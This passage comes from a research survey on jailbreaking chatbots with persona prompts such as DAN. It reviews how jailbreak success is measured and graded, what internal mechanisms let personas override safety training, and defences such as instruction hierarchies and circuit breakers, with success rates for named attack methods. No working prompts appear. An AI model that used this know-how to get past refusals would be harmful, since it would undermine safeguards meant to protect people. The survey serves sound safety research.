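The remaining possible explanations are the exact wording of the questions and the versions of the models. Shen's main results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from versions dated March 2023. The templates lost most of their effect on the GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released that November, so a test on later versions would find much lower rates. A difference in versions would also explain why Shen's team found GPT-4 no harder to jailbreak on average than GPT-3.5, while Yu's found it clearly more robust. That versions account for the disagreements is a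 guess, but it fits the numbers better than the other explanations do.

The two teams also drew different conclusions about whether longer prompts work better, though their results are compatible. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between length and success and concluded that length helps. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 and called it inconclusive. With only 55 templates, a correlation of 0.16 is indistinguishable from zero but also compatible with 0.21. Even the larger correlation is small, with length accounting for about 4% of the variation in success.

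Both teams found a few templates that worked much more often than the rest. Four of Yu's 448 templates succeeded more than half the time across all the topics and all three models. Five of Shen's had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Since users could copy whichever template they liked, the success rates of these few probably mattered more in practice than the averages.

### Jailbreaks with nothing in them

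A jailbreak can succeed by most measures and still produce a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a claim by Yong, Menghini and Bach that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4 43% of the time. Yong's team gave an answer about making a bomb as their example, but printed only its first lines. Souly's team sent GPT-4 the same question and read the full answers. GPT-4 did not refuse, but it recommended planning the device, gathering materials, assembling the parts and testing the result, which are generic steps that apply to building almost anything.

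Souly and colleagues blame such inflated claims partly on bad questions. They reviewed the 390 questions that Shen and colleagues had used and kept 35. They dropped all the questions on lobbying, government decisions and unlicensed professional advice, because models almost always answered them without a jailbreak. One health question asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" but listed no symptoms.

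The researchers' own question set, StrongREJECT, has 313 questions in six categories. They checked that the leading developers' models refused each one, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The second condition keeps the research from spreading dangerous information, but it also means that even a perfect answer gives the user little more than an hour of searching would.

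The other half of StrongREJECT is a way of scoring answers. A language model acting as grader reads the question and the answer and gives three marks. The first, *r*, is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if not. The other two, *s* and *c*, run from 1 to 5 and measure how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

The sum of *s* and *c* lies between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score between 0 and 1. A refusal makes the first bracket, and therefore the whole score, 0. If the model gives an answer that sounds plausible (*c* = 4) but has few details (*s* = 2), the score is (2 + 4 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. A check for refusals alone would count the same answer as a complete success.

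To check the automatic scores against human judgment, the StrongREJECT team paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to a sample of the questions. The raters imagined that they wanted to do the harmful thing and judged how much each answer would help them. The crudest automatic method, which searches an answer for stock phrases of refusal, overrated the jailbreaks by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-3.5, it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human raters (a correlation of −0.39). StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. HarmBench, a grader that other researchers released at about the same time, did nearly as well.

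Unlike the automatic graders that were too generous, OpenAI's moderation tool underrated the jailbreaks by 0.16. A tool that looks for offensive text can easily miss calm, polite instructions for doing something harmful.

Souly and colleagues then used StrongREJECT to score 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Four were persona prompts from Jailbreak Chat, including two versions of Developer Mode. Most of the 37 scored poorly, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The best methods used a second model to rewrite each request instead of relying on a fixed template. However, an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 methods for each question would average between 0.95 and 0.99.

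StrongREJECT is less useful for assessing erotica. Its questions on sexual content are about things like extortion, harassment and the distribution of illicit material. It also scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, which suits instructions better than love scenes.

### Does a jailbreak make the model worse?

Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks were making the answers worse, as well as sometimes failing to get past refusals. On an ordinary model, a poor score could reflect either refusal behavior or inability, so they ran two experiments to separate these causes.

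Researchers ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks affect the quality of a model's answers. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to forbidden questions and put the results to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin would have answered the questions anyway, so any change in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the second, they applied the same methods to 171 harmless exam questions and put those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals on normal models tended to produce worse answers.

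This is a tendency across 37 very different methods, so it doesn't show that a DAN prompt in particular makes a model less capable. Some of the methods encode the question or its answer in an unusual format, and the team noticed that these often produced especially bad answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neater way to measure the damage. Judging a recipe for a weapon takes expertise, but anyone can check a sum. They therefore made models refuse questions about maths and biology, used jailbreaks to get past those refusals, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

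tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The accuracy figures cover only the answers that the jailbreak obtained, so that a method's failures to get an answer do not lower its measured accuracy.

The tax, meaning the accuracy lost after a jailbreak, varied widely between attacks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally solves 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request cut that accuracy by 91%, to about eight correct answers in a hundred. The worst loss in any of the maths tests was 92%. Other attacks, including one that supplies the model with many example conversations, barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the model still had the knowledge after being trained or instructed to refuse.

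Part of the loss may come from garbled questions, since a model can easily spoil a maths problem when rewriting it. The team tried to prevent this with a variant that told the attacking model to change only the context.

A model that refuses maths is artificial, so the researchers also tested real safety training. They reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the same numbers and answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Two attacks got answers to more than 99%, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The strange subject matter alone did not explain the loss, because the researchers compared the results with versions of the same problems about unicorns and magic potions.

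Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones, and that harder problems did not increase the loss. They also found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. This differs from what Souly and colleagues found, though eight attacks is a small sample for detecting a trend. Both teams agree on the more important point that a jailbroken answer can be much worse than the model is capable of giving.

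Neither team measured the effect of a persona by itself, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a user lost by asking DAN instead of ChatGPT. None of the eight attacks in *The Jailbreak Tax* is a template like DAN. The attack that lowered maths accuracy the most may use role play, but it also rewrites the request and appeals to emotion. Souly's experiments included persona templates, but among 33 other methods.

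### One attack, three graders

The choice of grader was still causing trouble in October 2026. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with 50 harmful requests. They graded the results in three ways. The first was the old search for phrases of refusal. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions, which counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.5. (The plausible but vague answer in the worked example, with exactly 0.5, would just miss.)

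Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the StrongREJECT instructions. It was the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers they looked at merely translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor harmful.

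No grader was always stricter than the others, so readers can't simply correct for strictness. An example is the attack closest to a persona prompt, which sets the request inside a science-fiction story. It succeeded in 66% of cases by the search for phrases and 37% by the StrongREJECT instructions, but in none of 150 by the classifier. The classifier may have failed to recognise harmful content when a character in a story delivered it. If so, studies that rely on such classifiers may underestimate the success of persona prompts in particular.

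The three models tested are small, and two date from 2023. The team did not repeat the full experiment and claims no statistical significance. Souly's team checked the original grader against human ratings, but nobody has done so for this Qwen3 version, and Qwen3 also helped to construct two of the attacks. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too wide for these limitations to explain, but smaller differences in the results are less reliable.

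The success rates from the 2023 tests look mostly reliable. Shen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question, and Yu and colleagues had people read the replies, so neither result depends on a search for refusals. Yu's published success rate does include empty replies, but the score from 0 to 3 shows that there weren't many.

### Trying again

A user who gets a refusal can press the button again, and a model that picks its words partly at random may give a different reply. If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

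1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. Researchers could therefore report a success rate of 1% or 60% for the same attack, depending on how many tries they allow.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each. On a single try, Llama 2 had complied with none of them. After 100 tries, every request had produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and half had produced an answer that counted as harmful under the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers read the answers and put the true figure at about 42%, though by his own informal standard. Some of the rest were incoherent text with a few relevant words in it. A grader that makes occasional mistakes will often misjudge at least one of the 100 answers to a request.

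The formula assumes that each try is independent, which can be badly wrong for a fixed template. We can check this against the spread in Yu's results. For simulated AI prompts, the average success rate was 27%. If each of the five tries had an independent 27% chance of success, the success rates for individual pairings of prompt and question would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. If all five tries had always gone the same way, it would have been 0.44. The actual figure was 0.41, so a template that failed on a question once usually failed all five times.

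The best-of-five scores support the same conclusion, since they imply that roughly a third of the pairings got past a refusal at least once, whereas five independent tries with a 27% chance each would give 79%. Repeating a failed template gained the user very little. The results for the best of Souly's 37 methods suggest that switching to a different template worked better, which may be one reason why people wanted whole catalogues of templates.

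The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the science-fiction attack one answer per request and a rewriting attack up to 25, and the rewriting attack succeeded more often, by 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five answers, the science-fiction attack succeeded more often, by 66% to 16%. The new limit also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

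A fair test of a template would compare it with the same number of tries without one. Shen and colleagues did this by asking each question five times with each template and five times alone, and they counted every answer separately. Tests of many later attacks allow dozens of tries with the attack but only one with the plain question. On Llama 2, an attack that succeeded with half of the requests after a hundred tries would have done no better than asking each plain question a hundred times.

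## Why a persona could outweigh safety training

In 2023, telling a chatbot that it was now DAN often changed its answer to a question, even though the question and the chatbot's training stayed the same. Researchers' early explanations relied on what was known about how developers train models, and later ones relied on measurements inside models. The explanations overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether a jailbroken model fails to detect that a request is harmful or detects it and answers anyway.

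### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. On most questions these goals agree. A jailbreak prompt makes them conflict, so that a refusal would either disobey an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues give the example of the DAN prompt, whose many instructions about playing the character draw on the model's training to follow instructions. Its layout also makes the reply start as the character's own line, and the assistant's usual apology would be unlikely to follow that.

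Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand a request in an unusual form but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form, because safety training uses a much narrower range of text than the first stage of training. The team's clearest example was requests written in a computer encoding. GPT-3.5 usually couldn't understand them, but GPT-4 often could, and it answered some that it refused in plain English. A more capable model can therefore have more gaps in its safety training.

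To test for competing objectives, the team compared prompts that discouraged refusal with nearly identical prompts that did not. They used 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of these without a jailbreak. In one comparison, it answered seven requests with the prompt that discouraged refusal and two with the near copy. In another, it answered eight and none. The first difference could be chance, but the second is unlikely to be.

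With one character the researchers took from Jailbreak Chat, GPT-4 answered none of the requests when the character was in the user's message, but 53% when it was in the system prompt. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 had learned to give system instructions more weight, so they were more likely to outweigh its safety training.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to how developers train models. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, an earlier model, rewards the answers people prefer but penalises the model for moving too far from what it would have written before this training. Safety training of this kind is therefore a compromise between the two aims, and Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data would not remove the conflict.

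Anthropic's Claude v1.3 complicates this argument. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and report that all the role-play prompts failed on it. But their table gives one version of Developer Mode a 9% success rate, while the other three prompts from Jailbreak Chat scored zero. If extra training could block these characters so thoroughly, they must have succeeded on OpenAI's models at least partly because those models' safety training didn't cover them. But Claude also refused a harmless question when it came with a role-play prompt. It may have learned to refuse anything that looked like one, which would avoid the conflict without resolving it. Other kinds of jailbreak still worked on Claude.

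The team could not examine the inside of any of these models, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly, by writing prompts based on those ideas and seeing that the prompts worked. The idea of competing objectives is also so broad that nearly every successful jailbreak can count as an example, because nearly every jailbreak prompt contains instructions. Yu and colleagues got their highest success rate from prompts that combined several strategies, which is compatible with competing objectives but also with most other explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood.

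### The assistant as one character among many

Wei explains a persona mainly as a way of delivering instructions. Two months earlier, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) had given more importance to the character itself.

In the simplest kind of chatbot, they point out, a hidden introduction describes a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly write. This description of the role is short, and everything the user types adds to it or overwrites it. The training text, which includes novels, screenplays and interviews, contains many other roles, including the rogue AI of science fiction, which DAN clearly resembles.

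Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser who has not settled on a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has not picked one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In the same way, each message narrows the range of characters the model might play, and a persona prompt narrows it abruptly.

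A jailbreak therefore does not reveal what the chatbot is really like. When DAN told users that it wanted to become a real person, the chatbot was producing a line that suited the character. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbot behavior as "role-play all the way down", and the ordinary assistant is a character too.

This argument is conceptual and has no experiments behind it. The researchers also make clear that it describes the model before safety training, which is what a persona prompt has to overcome. The argument can't explain on its own why one character succeeds and another fails. Claude v1.3 was presumably also trained on text about rogue AIs, but it still refused to play them.

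### Activations and directions

To test these ideas more directly, researchers had to look inside models. They can do this when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

A model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

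Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. They run the model on two groups of texts, average the activations in each group and subtract:

r = (1/n) Σ h(x) − (1/m) Σ h(y)

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and token, *x* runs over *n* harmful requests, and *y* runs over *m* harmless ones. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Averaging tends to cancel out differences in topic and wording within each group.

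In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to thirteen open chat models, using 128 requests of each kind. They calculated a direction for many layers and positions, then picked the one that controlled refusal best. The models normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer once the researchers removed this direction from their activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since the intervention works both ways, the direction evidently helps to cause refusal.

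Removing the direction barely affected most of the models' scores on general tests, which suggests that the jailbreak prompts caused the loss of accuracy reported in *The Jailbreak Tax*. The models' personality in conversation also did not change in preliminary experiments, so a model can apparently stop refusing without becoming a different character.

Removing the direction did not always stop a model from refusing. When the researchers used the safety system prompt that comes with Meta's Llama 2, the 70-billion-parameter version complied with only 4.4% of 159 harmful requests after they removed the direction, compared with 62.9% without the system prompt. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions that can control refusal, which complicates the idea of a single direction.

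It is also unclear what the direction represents. The harmful requests in the study were nearly always the ones the models refused, so *r* could stand for harm, refusal or a mixture of both, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the method to two newer models with about eight billion parameters each, groups prompts by whether the model refused them, which should get closer to refusal itself.

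The team tested how one jailbreak, a string of nonsense characters, affected this direction in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. Across 128 harmful requests, the string reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the string. A long persona prompt might also draw attention away from the request, but the team did not test one.

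### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did include persona prompts. They combined 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and tested them on four open models, two of them versions of Vicuna. For each type that worked well, they calculated a "jailbreak vector":

v = (1/n) Σ [h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

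This is another difference of means, measuring how adding the jailbreak shifts the activation on average. In the Vicuna models, prompts with an evil persona shifted the activation in similar ways, and prompts that dictated a style of writing formed a separate group. The grouping was less clear in the other two models.

All the vectors also pointed in partly similar directions. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0.

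Part of this similarity may come from the extra text that most of the jailbreaks add around a request, because the researchers compared the jailbreaks with the bare request. But the vectors also had the effects one would expect if they captured what makes a jailbreak work. When the researchers subtracted the Developer Mode vector while the models answered many types of previously successful jailbreaks, the success rate on three of the models fell from 100% to between 0% and 4%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size only lowered it to between 57% and 66%. Adding the Developer Mode vector to plain harmful requests made the same three models answer about half of them or more.

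Persona prompts therefore seem to work partly in the same way as jailbreaks that contain no character, including strings of nonsense. This favours explanations that apply to many kinds of prompt, such as competing objectives, over one that depends entirely on role-play.

Ball and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look harmless to the model. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, and used the difference of means to measure perceived harm. Most of the successful jailbreaks lowered this measure at the end of the request, but the size of the drop did not predict success. Prompts that buried the request among unrelated writing tasks caused the biggest drops but were not the most successful. On Qwen 14B, a prompt that assigned an evil character succeeded 97% of the time with a comparatively small drop.

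The researchers point out that these results are correlational. They show that perceived harm often falls when a jailbreak works, but the fall may not be the cause.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

If the assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to find it among a model's activations and see whether a jailbreak moves the model away from it. Chen and colleagues developed the tools for this in 2025. They called them persona vectors, and each is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain description of the trait. The vector is again a difference of means, and researchers can use it to monitor a model as well as to change its behaviour.

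Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this from single traits to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and demon. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five different introductions. The team averaged the activations for each role and looked for the line along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this line ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to sober professional ones. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, but far from the extremes on the other main lines of variation. The team defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles.

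In a test of 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona suited to it, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant persona reduced the harmful answers considerably. The models usually still responded to the question, but with a harmless answer. For example, Llama 3.3, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against businesses that damage the environment. After the push, it suggested boycotts and reports to the regulator.

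This is quite different from switching refusal back on. It is the best evidence that a persona affects what the model treats as a suitable answer, as well as whether it answers.

Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the team had a model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second question. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The type of character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant. When the researchers kept the activations within the assistant's normal range, even their best setting removed only about 60% of the harmful answers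 to persona prompts.

Lu and colleagues also found that the effect of a persona can wear off. They told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, and its activations moved well away from the assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved them further, but requests for practical explanations brought them back. After enough practical requests, in half of the runs, Qwen refused to answer a question about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier. Across the team's simulated conversations, the model's position depended much more on the latest message than on its previous position.

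The study also partly answers the main objection to Shanahan's argument, which is that it concerned models before safety training. Lu's team took the axis from chat models and applied it to two models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. Pushing these models along it towards the assistant made them describe themselves more like therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant seems to be built partly from human characters that were already in the model. Later training moves the model towards this character but, in the researchers' words, "only loosely tethers" it there.

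Most of the personas in the study were tailored to the question, as the eco-extremist was, whereas DAN is a general-purpose character. The researchers assume that the assistant corresponds to a straight line through the space of activations, which they say is probably wrong in some respects.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averaging over many prompts can hide differences between them, so *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tries to explain individual jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja started with a request the model had refused and a jailbreak version of it that had succeeded. They then looked for the fewest internal changes that would make the model refuse the jailbreak version too.

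To make the changes understandable, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many separate concepts. People label the concepts by looking at the texts that trigger them. The method estimates which concept to change, and at which token, to bring the start of the answer closest to the original refusal. It copies that concept's value from the refused request, recalculates and repeats.

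The researchers tested this on four open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, for which 225 jailbreaks qualified, restoring refusal took about six changes on average. The other three needed between nine and twelve. Two earlier methods usually failed even after twenty changes.

In one case that Kumar and Ahuja describe in detail, a version of Developer Mode got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. They restored the refusal with just two changes in a middle layer. They strengthened a concept that normally responds to harmful requests, including those about violence, sex and crime, and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. They conclude that the prompt had suppressed a signal linked to refusal and made the request look like ordinary programming.

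That explanation fits a prompt about developers, but it rests on a single case and on people's labels for the concepts. In an earlier layer, restoring the refusal took five changes, and the last strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. The researchers think they probably misunderstood the concept.

The method decides where to make changes by pairing each token of the long jailbreak prompt with a token of the short original request. When Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens at random, the method worked about as well. They call this counterintuitive and say it needs more investigation. It makes any explanation based on the role of a particular word in the request harder to trust.

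The method's reported failures are especially relevant to persona prompts. To save computing time, the method uses only the first token of the answer. Some Developer Mode prompts produce a refusal followed by a second, uncensored answer, so the reply begins with the same word as a genuine refusal and the method has almost nothing to correct. The jailbreak and the original request drew the same first word in 10% of cases on Llama and 5.5% on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly in a few types of jailbreak.

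### Does the model still recognise harm?

In these studies, a model "recognises" harm if its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues measured a drop in perceived harm, which suggests that jailbreaks interfere with this recognition. The Developer Mode case suggests the same, since a harmful request there looked partly like a request for code.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that in 90% of successful jailbreaks the model still represented the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues note that this work covered only two types of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2025. *Minionese* reports that they found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal slightly later, in the standard text that precedes the answer. They could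 change one without changing the other. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

The disagreement may come partly from where researchers took their measurements. Arditi and colleagues measured their direction after the request, where Zhao's team later found the signal for refusal. A weaker signal there could mean that the model had stopped refusing but still recognized the harm. Ball and colleagues saw a similar risk in their own measure, so they repeated the analysis using the average over all the tokens. The drop in perceived harm remained but was smaller in three of the four models.

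The evidence suggests that a model given a persona prompt detects the harm in a request and complies anyway. The evil character on Qwen 14B succeeded almost every time, with only a small drop in perceived harm. The replies that begin with a refusal and then answer the question also suggest that the model had not misclassified the request as harmless, although it may have written the refusal only because the prompt asked for two contrasting answers. This fits both of the 2023 explanations, because a model can comply with a request it detects as harmful whether it is following competing instructions or playing a villain.

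One explanation is unlikely to hold for every jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja cite evidence that different strategies get past refusal in different ways, and that different kinds of request may depend on different concepts. If so, a persona that obtains erotica might work somewhat differently from one that obtains malware, though none of these studies compared the two.

### Open models and commercial chatbots

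| Study | Models | Evidence about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude v1.3 | Answers only |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 open models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Removing and adding a refusal direction |
| Ball and colleagues | 4 open models, 7 to 14 billion | Jailbreak vectors and perceived harm |
| Lu and colleagues | 3 open models, 27 to 70 billion | Distance from the default assistant |
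| Kumar and Ahuja | 4 open models, 2 to 27 billion | Fewest changes that restore refusal |

Some of these findings come only from small models. The evidence for Ball's shared component and drop in perceived harm comes from models with up to 14 billion parameters. Arditi's analysis of the nonsense string used a single model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the Developer Mode case comes from one with 8 billion. The refusal direction and the Assistant Axis have better support, since researchers found them in models from several developers and in models with around 70 billion parameters.

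Even those larger models were not the most capable of their time. Lu's team either left out models that reason at length before answering or switched the reasoning off. They also chose models with a simpler design than many commercial ones. Arditi and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to the best proprietary models.

OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so Wei and colleagues could test those models but not examine their internals. The other teams studied the internals of models that most DAN users had never tried. Their studies show how a persona can overcome safety training in a language model. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happened in ChatGPT in 2023, because developers train chatbots in broadly similar ways, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check.

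## How developers responded

OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the jailbreak templates that had worked on earlier versions. Shen and colleagues tested the same forbidden questions and templates on three versions of the model from different dates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No template | Large families, average | Large families, best | Small families, average | Small families, best |
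|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The baseline rate hardly moved, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. But the November version answered a forbidden question typed on its own about four times as often as one with a typical template from the large families in front of it. Even the best of those templates got answers only slightly more often than no template.

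Of the 55 templates from the large families, 39 now succeeded less than a tenth of the time. When the researchers attached harmless questions to the failed templates, such as what one plus one equals, the model refused those too, so it was evidently reacting to the template. Shen and colleagues suspect a safeguard that OpenAI did not disclose. It would be hard to tell from outside whether this was extra training or a separate filter.

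Success rates fell nearly as much for obscure templates as for famous ones, so the safeguard covered more than a list of famous prompts. It still depended on wording, though. Reworded templates regained part of their effect, with average success rates between 27% and 39%. Three of the 129 obscure templates still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

Refusing to do a sum because it comes with a DAN prompt does little harm, since the user can ask without the prompt. A defence like this is more likely to harm people who write long instructions for games and stories, because those instructions resemble jailbreak prompts in meaning. The test with harmless questions used only jailbreak templates, so it did not measure how often the November version refused these people.

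### Filters around the model

Outside filters reduced jailbreak success much less than the November update did. On the March version, OpenAI's moderation tool cut the average template's success rate by 9.1 percentage points, the OpenChatKit model by 3.0 and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails by 1.9. On malware questions, where the average template succeeded 64.0% of the time, the three filters cut the rate by 4.9, 1.8 and 3.1 points, respectively. On pornography questions, where it succeeded 83.8% of the time, the moderation tool cut the rate by 11.4 points and OpenChatKit by 2.8, while NeMo-Guardrails made no difference.

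NeMo-Guardrails uses a language model to check whether a question breaks the rules. It had a particular weakness in this test because that model was the same March version of GPT-3.5 that the templates were already getting past.

OpenAI's tool looks far better against the most effective template, cutting its success rate by 43.1 points, but the cut was 83.3 points on health questions and only 19.3 on malware. The tool had blocked none of the health answers when no template was used. Its categories cover content such as violence, sexual material and harassment, so it was probably reacting to the character's language rather than the medical advice. Virus code delivered in polite language mostly got through.

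Shen and colleagues blame the filters' training data, which limits what the filters can recognise. They cite a reply that contained no explicit hate speech but suggested what sort of hate speech to write. The test used only forbidden questions, so it doesn't show how often the filters would have blocked harmless questions.

### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI researchers proposed a more general remedy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They argued that models were too easy to attack because they gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then text from web pages or other tools.

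The model needed examples of when to obey a lower-ranking instruction and when to ignore one. For the first kind, the team split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions and placed these at different ranks. They trained the model to give the same answer it would have given to the whole request. When an instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, they trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent, or to refuse if that left it with nothing to do.

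Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. The team left jailbreaks out of the training to see whether the model would learn to resist them anyway, and it apparently did. Resistance improved by more than 30% on prompts that combined unsafe requests with known jailbreaks, including those from Jailbreak Chat. GPT-4 judged these answers only on whether the model had refused, so the result doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers were.

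Two details make the jailbreak result harder to interpret. First, persona prompts were not entirely new to the model, because its training included users telling it that it was now DAN, as an example of an instruction to refuse. Second, the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a model that simply followed the ranking would have obeyed them. The gain must therefore have come from something else, most likely a general tendency to resist text that looks like an attack.

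The over-refusal tests support that reading. On most of them, the trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as well as before. It did worse on permitted requests attached to prompts from Jailbreak Chat and on innocent questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues designed those two tests to provoke mistakes, and they expected no noticeable harm in ordinary use. The method adds no separate check to each answer, so it should cost little to run.

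Ranking instructions works better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. A request for malware may not contradict any message in the conversation, because the rule against it exists only in the model's safety training. Ranking helps more if the model developer's own rules are explicitly ranked highest, as in OpenAI's Model Spec. It is less clear how well models can learn so many levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for five levels and reports that no published method had handled more than three or four.

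### Training that acts on internal states

Other researchers worked on the activations inside the model, where harmful requests and refusals produce measurable patterns. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model unable to continue a harmful answer, whatever prompt had triggered it.

They used two collections of text. One contained harmful answers, and for models that already refused well, the team removed the requests that went with them. The other contained ordinary conversations and proper refusals. They then trained a copy of the model, comparing its activations *h′* with the original's *h*, and applied a different penalty to each collection:

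harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

ordinary text: ‖h − h′‖

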